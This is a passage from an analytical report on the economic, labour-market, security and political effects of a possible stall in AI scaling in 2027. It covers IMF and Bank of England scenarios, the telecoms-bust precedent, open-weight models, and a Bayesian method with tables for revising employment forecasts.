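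Debt could make this worse. Chipmakers and cloud companies have invested in AI developers, which use the money to buy chips and computing from them. The IMF counted $300 billion of deals between large infrastructure providers and weaker AI companies over three years, plus $650 billion of debt, backed by $1.4 trillion in future commitments, according to UA.News' *IMF warns AI stock decline threatens financial stability*. In Stan (2026), *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, Jason Wu of the IMF describes a "triple whammy" if a developer's sales disappointed: its suppliers' stakes in it would lose value, its debts would become harder to repay and it might never make the purchases it promised.

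In November, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that circular financing was not yet large enough to worry about, though it was growing quickly and shifting towards debt (Asianet Newsable's *IMF’s Georgieva Sees Little More AI Market Correction Ahead*).

A stall would also make compute cheaper. Training and experiments used about two thirds of AI's power in 2025, so if developers halved that work, owners would need new customers for about a third of all AI chips. The electricity to run and cool an H100 costs about 9 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who needs $2 an hour to repay a loan would still rather rent the chip out for 50 cents an hour than switch it off. If the owner went bankrupt, whoever bought the chips cheaply could make a profit at 50 cents.

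The insurer might then pay 50 cents per claim instead of $2, and firms that had found AI too expensive could start using it. A stall caused by falling returns would therefore first threaten the jobs of people who build and finance AI, and later those of people whose work existing models can do. A recession might cause the second group to lose their jobs sooner. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that US firms made most of their cuts to routine jobs in and around recessions. But a firm short of cash may postpone the software project that would replace its clerks.

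### How much of the economy depends on the boom

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the boom has added to the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the rise in share prices brought the totals to 0.6% and 0.3 points. In a labour force of about 170 million, 0.3 points means roughly half a million fewer unemployed people.

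Building data centres has little direct effect on US GDP because most of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that imports made up 75% of that increase. If a company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports. Cancelling the order would leave US GDP unchanged, and Taiwan would lose the production. Almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*.

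Share prices affect American jobs more directly. Bivens calculates in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that a 25% fall in US share prices would make households about $10 trillion poorer. People cut their spending by around 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so they would spend $200 billion less, about 0.65% of GDP. Restaurants and car dealers would then need fewer staff, including in towns with no data centre.

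The IMF and the Bank of England have published more severe scenarios. The IMF's October scenario appears in *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026), and the Bank's July scenario appears in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

| Estimate | What goes wrong | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The building boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | US growth about 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
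| IMF | AI investment and asset prices fall sharply | US output 1.8% lower and world output 1.1% lower by 2028 |
| Bank of England | A fall in AI shares spreads to the UK | UK GDP lower by up to 2.2 points |

If unemployment responded to output as it does in Furman's results, about 1.5 million more Americans would be out of work in the IMF's scenario. The US might still avoid a recession. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3% in 2027, so the economy would grow slightly even if the whole loss of output came in that year. An IMF official also thought a global recession unlikely in this scenario.

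Furman calls the model "not the definitive truth". It treats households, businesses and markets as large groups, so it can't trace how one AI developer's default would affect its lenders. That makes it least reliable for the kind of bust that falling returns might cause. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in July that heavy borrowing and the market's concentration in a few companies could amplify a fall in AI shares. Euro area banks have little direct exposure, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), but losses could reach them through investment funds and other firms they deal with.

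Some economists think the United States depends on the boom much more than Furman believes. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that without data centres the country would "basically be in a recession". By contrast, Goldman Sachs economists put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Much of this disagreement is about whether to subtract imports, and Goldman is right to do so for estimating how many American jobs a bust would eliminate.

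People who think the economy depends heavily on AI often cite Furman's earlier calculation that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without data centres and related technology. But he added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the loss (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). A bust could also lower interest rates and electricity prices. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and some of that lost investment would probably return if borrowing became cheaper. But central banks might be slow to cut rates while inflation is still high.

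### What the telecoms bust left behind

The closest precedent is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and many believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the chief US telecoms regulator, told the Senate that almost 500,000 people had lost their jobs and about $2 trillion of market value had disappeared. Employment at US telecoms operators fell from about 1.4 million in 2001 to just over 1 million in 2006, according to government statistics. Mergers and better equipment would have eliminated some of those jobs anyway.

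Furman's estimate of half a million people covers the whole economy, while Powell's figure covers one industry. If Furman is right, an AI bust would therefore be milder for American workers than the telecoms bust was, even though AI investment is already larger relative to the economy than telecoms investment was. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* discusses a projection that spending on the AI build-out will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, so a bust in 2029 could do more damage than one in 2027.

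Most of the fibre lay unused after the crash, and some was sold very cheaply. Global Crossing, which ran an international network, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. With far less debt to repay, the new owners of such networks could charge much lower prices. Cheap capacity helped online video spread, but it also helped American firms move call centres and programming work to India. Cheap compute after an AI bust could likewise create new businesses and eliminate existing jobs.

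Cheap computing after a stall would probably not last as long as cheap bandwidth did after the telecom bust. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, while many chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete by the early 2030s. Data-centre buildings and grid connections would last longer than the chips. The size of the glut is uncertain, because much of the fibre was idle even during the telecom boom, whereas AI companies are now short of chips.

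### Open-weight models would catch up

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable chips can run and modify it. The best ones, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models. Suppose the gap is eight months, which is about nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent rate of progress. If progress continued, the best closed model would score about 188 at the end of 2027 and the best open one about 179. If closed models stalled at 176, open models could catch up during 2027, though they would end the year slightly weaker than if progress had continued.

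If scaling stalled, the leading companies could no longer charge extra for a better model, which would help their customers and hurt their investors. The ECB names competition from cheaper models as a threat to AI companies' valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. A stall could therefore lower share prices even if no developer cancelled an order.

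Safeguards would become harder to enforce. A company can block suspicious users of a model it runs on its own servers, but not users of a copy on someone else's. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still well above the 33% its predecessor had scored.

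Open models might not catch up completely. If scarce inputs caused the stall, their developers would be short of chips too. They may also choose to stop publishing their best work. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without the weights.

### Cyberattacks and influence campaigns

Attackers can do a lot of harm with existing models. The Bank of England wrote in July that frontier models were increasingly able to find and exploit software flaws at scale. In November it said more sophisticated agents and open-weight models were making cyber risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

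A stall would leave these tools in attackers' hands, but it could eventually help defenders. A software company can search its own code with a model as good as the attackers' and fix the flaws it finds, but it has to search again whenever a better model comes out. If models stopped improving, the company would have time to work through the flaws. A hospital whose scanner runs on software that nobody updates any more would not benefit, and more people would be able to attack it as open models caught up.

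A stall would hardly affect influence campaigns, because they rarely need better text. In October OpenAI described an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to get nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. The operation's AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. The operators mainly struggled to find an audience, and a better model would help only partly with that.

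### Electricity bills, jobs and voters

Candidates from both parties in the 2026 US midterms campaigned on job losses and on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so its effect on the overall result was probably small.

A stall caused by a shortage of power would worsen anger over electricity bills, since data centres would keep competing with households for power. A stall caused by falling returns would reduce demand for power but might leave customers paying for equipment that nobody needs. If a utility with a million customers spent $1 billion on lines for data centres that never opened, recovering the money over 20 years would cost each customer $50 a year before interest. Some regulators have tried to prevent this. In Ohio,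 large new data centres must pay for most of the power they reserve even if they don't use it.

Anger about jobs would probably outlast a stall of either kind. A stall might calm people who fear what AI will do next, but firms would keep adopting existing models and hiring fewer beginners. An investment bust would add layoffs and shrink people's savings. Seven technology companies make up more than 35% of the S&P 500 share index, so someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks it has over $35,000 in those seven. If their shares fell by half, that person would lose at least $17,500, even if no other company's shares fell.

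## How to revise a social forecast as evidence of a stall comes in

Nobody will learn on one particular day in 2027 that scaling has stalled. Evidence will arrive over months, from training runs, prices and cancelled orders, and much of it will be ambiguous. Scarce inputs and falling returns would also affect jobs differently, so a forecaster should keep them apart. One way to do this has four steps:

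1. List the outcomes: progress continues or speeds up, it stalls from scarce inputs, or it stalls from falling returns. A slowdown too mild to count as a stall belongs with continued progress.
2. Give each outcome a probability, so that the three add up to 100%.
3. Forecast employment, wages and so on separately for each outcome.
4. Multiply each forecast by its outcome's probability and add the results. When new evidence arrives, change the probabilities and do the sum again.

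News about AI progress usually changes only the probabilities. A better study of how AI affects hiring would change the separate forecasts instead.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in a probability:

P(stall given the signal) = P(stall) × P(signal given a stall) / P(signal)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of a stall in 2027, a round number chosen for the example. The signal is that no released model sets a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between January and April. Suppose that this would happen 60% of the time in a stall and 15% of the time otherwise, since even in a good year releases can bunch together. In 1,000 imagined versions of 2027:

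| | Stall | No stall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| No new record by April | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| New record by April | 40 | 765 | 805 |

If April ends without a record, the chance of a stall rises from 10% to about 31% (60 out of 195). A stall is still less likely than not, because the starting chance was so low. If a record does come, the chance falls to about 5% (40 out of 805).

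The strength of a signal is the ratio of the two percentages, which here is 60 to 15, or 4. A signal with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against a stall, even if it looks alarming.

### Signals to watch in 2027

The percentages below are rough judgements of how often each signal would appear under each outcome. Nobody has enough past stalls to measure them.

| Signal during 2027 | Progress continues | Scarce inputs | Falling returns | Value as evidence |
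|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score up less than 3 points by the end of September | 5% | 80% | 80% | Strong for either kind of stall |
| Lowest published pretraining loss barely falls | 25% | 60% | 70% | Weak |
| A much larger training run misses its predicted loss | 10% | 10% | 60% | Strong for falling returns |
| No developer trains with much more compute than in 2026 | 25% | 75% | 50% | Moderate for scarce inputs |
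| Chip rental and memory prices rise sharply | 50% | 80% | 10% | Weak for a stall, but separates the two kinds |
| Developers cancel sites and chip orders | 10% | 15% | 60% | Strong for falling returns |
| Cost of a fixed capability falls less than twofold in a year | 5% | 40% | 10% | Strong for scarce inputs |

The ECI is the best single signal, but its slope is easy to misread. Epoch AI switched the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, and comparing scores from before and after the switch could produce a false jump or flat stretch.

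It also helps to track each company separately, because several companies' progress flattening together would be stronger evidence of a stall than one leader having a bad year. In a recent forum comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, and the leading score followed whichever company was ahead. If both speed-ups came from scaling up reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, both could fade.

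Flat loss deserves little weight, because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 while its models improved quickly. Even a large run that misses its target could mislead. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it fixed the problems. The post cites the company's president, Greg Brockman, who described its March 2026 model as the combined result of two years of research. If that's right, a failed run in 2027 might be an engineering failure that the same company fixes in 2028. It would be much harder to explain two developers independently missing their predictions as engineering failures.

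Chip prices are hard to interpret without shipment figures. If prices rise while shipments stay flat, supply is short. If both fall, demand has weakened, and if prices fall while shipments grow, supply is probably catching up. Shipments have recently grown so fast that a single flat quarter would not be alarming. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and that the total computing power shipped doubled.

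Cancelled sites count only if the developer had money and equipment committed to them.

A deliberate pause can produce several of these signals at once. If the leading developers had announced pauses, the lack of a new ECI record by April might be 45% likely without a stall, instead of 15%. The same evidence would then raise the chance of a stall from 10% to only 13%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates limits on compute or research methods, which slow capability gains, from longer testing before release, which delays only what the public sees. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had a delay of the second kind when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

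Some signals would point to a speed-up instead of a stall. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, with AI supplying the ideas as it has in mathematics. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to watch what share of model development AI does. A sharp rise in that share would favour a speed-up only if capability scores rose too, since AI could do more of the work without speeding it up.

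### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

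Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Forecasters don't underestimate every technology, either. They expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

Later forecasts of AI were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026. Todd attributes some of the early misses to uncertainty in 2025 about whether the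 faster trend since 2024 would last, which made a forecast halfway between the old and new trends seem prudent.

This spring, many forecasters gave timelines that implied something close to a stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from three hours to eight is about 1.4 doublings, which would take until early 2027 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

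Cautious forecasts have done better on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or total employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in a well-known set of predictions for 2026. The technical claims mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

So a forecaster should start close to the trend on capability and be slow to predict dramatic changes in jobs from it. But all of this evidence comes from years in which the trend held or steepened, when anyone who extended the trend would have looked wise. We can't tell from those years whether such forecasters would notice a real stall in time.

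### What the prediction questions imply about jobs

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks directly what a stall would do to employment. One question in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* assumes that AI benchmark scores stagnate, leaving models at roughly their 2026 level. These are the median forecasts of the change in US employment from 2025:

| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
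|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 5 June 2026 | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Overall, 5 December 2026 | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| If AI benchmarks stagnate, 5 December 2026 | | +0.9% | +0.7% |

Stagnation raises the forecast by 1.8 percentage points for 2030 and 2.9 for 2035, or very roughly 3 million and 5 million jobs. Both changes are larger than the surveyed economists' figures imply, though the comparison is inexact because participation and employment are different measures.

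Only 36 people answered the stagnation question for 2030 and 48 for 2035, and they weren't all the same people who made the overall forecasts. They were also very unsure. The middle half of the combined forecast for 2035, assuming stagnation, runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of 6%.

The forecasters' reasons matter as much as their medians. One forecaster quoted on Metaculus expects existing AI to have "wide and shallow" effects after a stall, because people will keep finding ways to get more out of it but the labour market will have time to adjust. The reasons listed under Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* include a possible crash in technology shares and the likelihood that today's abilities get much cheaper, both of which would reduce employment. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding?*,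 mention a slump like the dot-com bust that would lower employment in 2030 in particular.

### How far to move each forecast

The next table gives rough changes to today's forecasts if a forecaster became certain of an outcome. Each cell lists the changes for 2028, 2030 and 2040, in that order. The figures for participation and wealth start from the gaps between the economists' scenarios in the study by Karger and colleagues, with 2040 placed between their 2030 and 2050 forecasts. The other figures are judgements.

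| Measure | Progress speeds up | Stall from scarce inputs | Stall from falling returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New graduates' unemployment (points) | +0.5, +1.5, +3 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Labour force participation (points) | −0.5, −1.5, −2 | 0, +0.5, +0.3 | −0.2, +0.5, +1 |
| Median wage after inflation | 0%, +1%, +3% | 0%, −0.5%, −1% | −0.5%, −1%, −2% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10% (points) | +0.5, +2, +3.5 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1, −1.5 |
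| Chance of serious unrest over jobs | up a tenth, up a half, up a half | 0, down a tenth, 0 | up a quarter, 0, down a quarter |

A forecaster who already thought it 90% likely that progress would continue at its recent pace should hardly change the forecast if it does. If learning that a stall had happened would raise the 2040 participation forecast by one point, ruling out a stall should lower it by only about 0.1 points.

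Unemployment among new graduates serves here as a proxy for entry-level hiring. The median Metaculus forecast is 7.9% for 2027, 9.5% for 2030 and 10.5% for 2035. A stall would remove only part of that rise, because most of it could come from firms adopting models they can already buy. If progress sped up, models would take over more of the work that beginners do, and firms would need fewer experienced people to check it.

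The direction of wages is the least certain part of the forecast. Faster progress makes workers more productive but may give them a smaller share of what they produce. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, US output is 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but pay for office and other mental work is 11.5% lower. Pay for other work grows faster than it would without AI. The median wage could therefore rise slightly while programmers and accountants suffer large losses and nurses and electricians gain.

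If falling returns caused the stall, share prices would drop at once. Inequality would narrow quickly because the richest tenth own most shares, but poorer people would be no better off. If scarce inputs caused the stall instead, the owners of chips would keep charging high prices.

There is no published forecast of unrest to start from. The Metaculus hub has questions on topics ranging from nurses' pay to humanities degrees, but none on protests or strikes. Someone who gave serious unrest over jobs a 10% chance in 2028 might raise that to 12% or 13% after an investment bust. Political leadership and ordinary economic conditions could easily affect unrest more than AI does.

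To put the steps together, suppose the forecaster's 10% for a stall consisted of 4% for scarce inputs and 6% for falling returns, and that developers then began cancelling sites and chip orders. Using the percentages for that signal, the probabilities change as follows:

| Outcome | Before | After | Participation in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues or speeds up | 90% | 68% | 59.6% |
| Stall from scarce inputs | 4% | 5% | 60.0% |
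| Stall from falling returns | 6% | 27% | 60.7% |
| Combined forecast | | | 59.7% before, 59.9% after |

The chance of a stall has more than tripled, and the forecast has risen by 0.2 points, equivalent to about 600,000 people today.

### Why later dates usually move more

A year of lost progress changes little in 2028, because employers have already chosen most of the software they will use in 2027 and jobs disappear gradually. Patrick Molgaard, a forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, gives the example of people who processed photographic film. Their work was nearly obsolete by 2010, but it took until 2015 for half of the jobs to go. Differences in capability build up over time, however, and if the models of 2040 are no better than those of 2027, firms will have run out of new tasks to hand over.

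An investment bust reverses this pattern, because firms tend to put off automation layoffs until a recession. If a stall from falling returns caused a bust in 2028, firms might make several years of job cuts at once, while the forecast for 2040 might barely change or even improve.

A stall caused by scarce inputs is another exception, because shortages are temporary. The chip factories and power plants that were late in 2027 will have been running for a decade by 2040, so its largest effect is probably around 2030.

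Short-term forecasts also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Between June and December 2026, the Metaculus median for 2027 rose by 0.8 points, several times the change in the medians for later years, even though models improved a great deal in those months.

### Common errors

If models stop improving in 2027, firms will still have the 2027 models, which can do far more than the first ChatGPT. A forecaster who went back to a pre-ChatGPT projection would therefore leave out any further effect of existing AI on jobs. Forecasters on Metaculus allow for this effect. Their median forecast for 2035 with stagnant AI is employment growth of only 0.7%, while US government projections have employment growing by about 3% over a decade. Some of that gap may reflect pessimism about immigration or ageing.

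Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the ECI and METR's time horizon both go flat, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the results were independent, together they would raise a 10% chance of a stall to 64%. If both measures went flat because they had run out of hard enough tests, the first result would raise the chance to 31% and the second would add nothing. Similarly, ten press articles about one disappointing model are usually one piece of evidence.

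The worst mistake is probably to assume that being sure about AI progress justifies being sure about jobs. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Dario Amodei's warning of mass unemployment with Goldman Sachs's expectation that unemployment will rise temporarily by about half a percentage point. It traces the gap to two disagreements, about how capable AI will become and about how fast firms will use it. A stall would help resolve the first disagreement but leave most of the second unresolved. Better benchmark scores also don't translate neatly into useful work. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests.

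Most of the surveyed economists' uncertainty about participation would also remain if they knew which scenario would occur. A forecaster who learns that AI has stalled should therefore shift the middle of the range a little and leave the range almost as wide as before.
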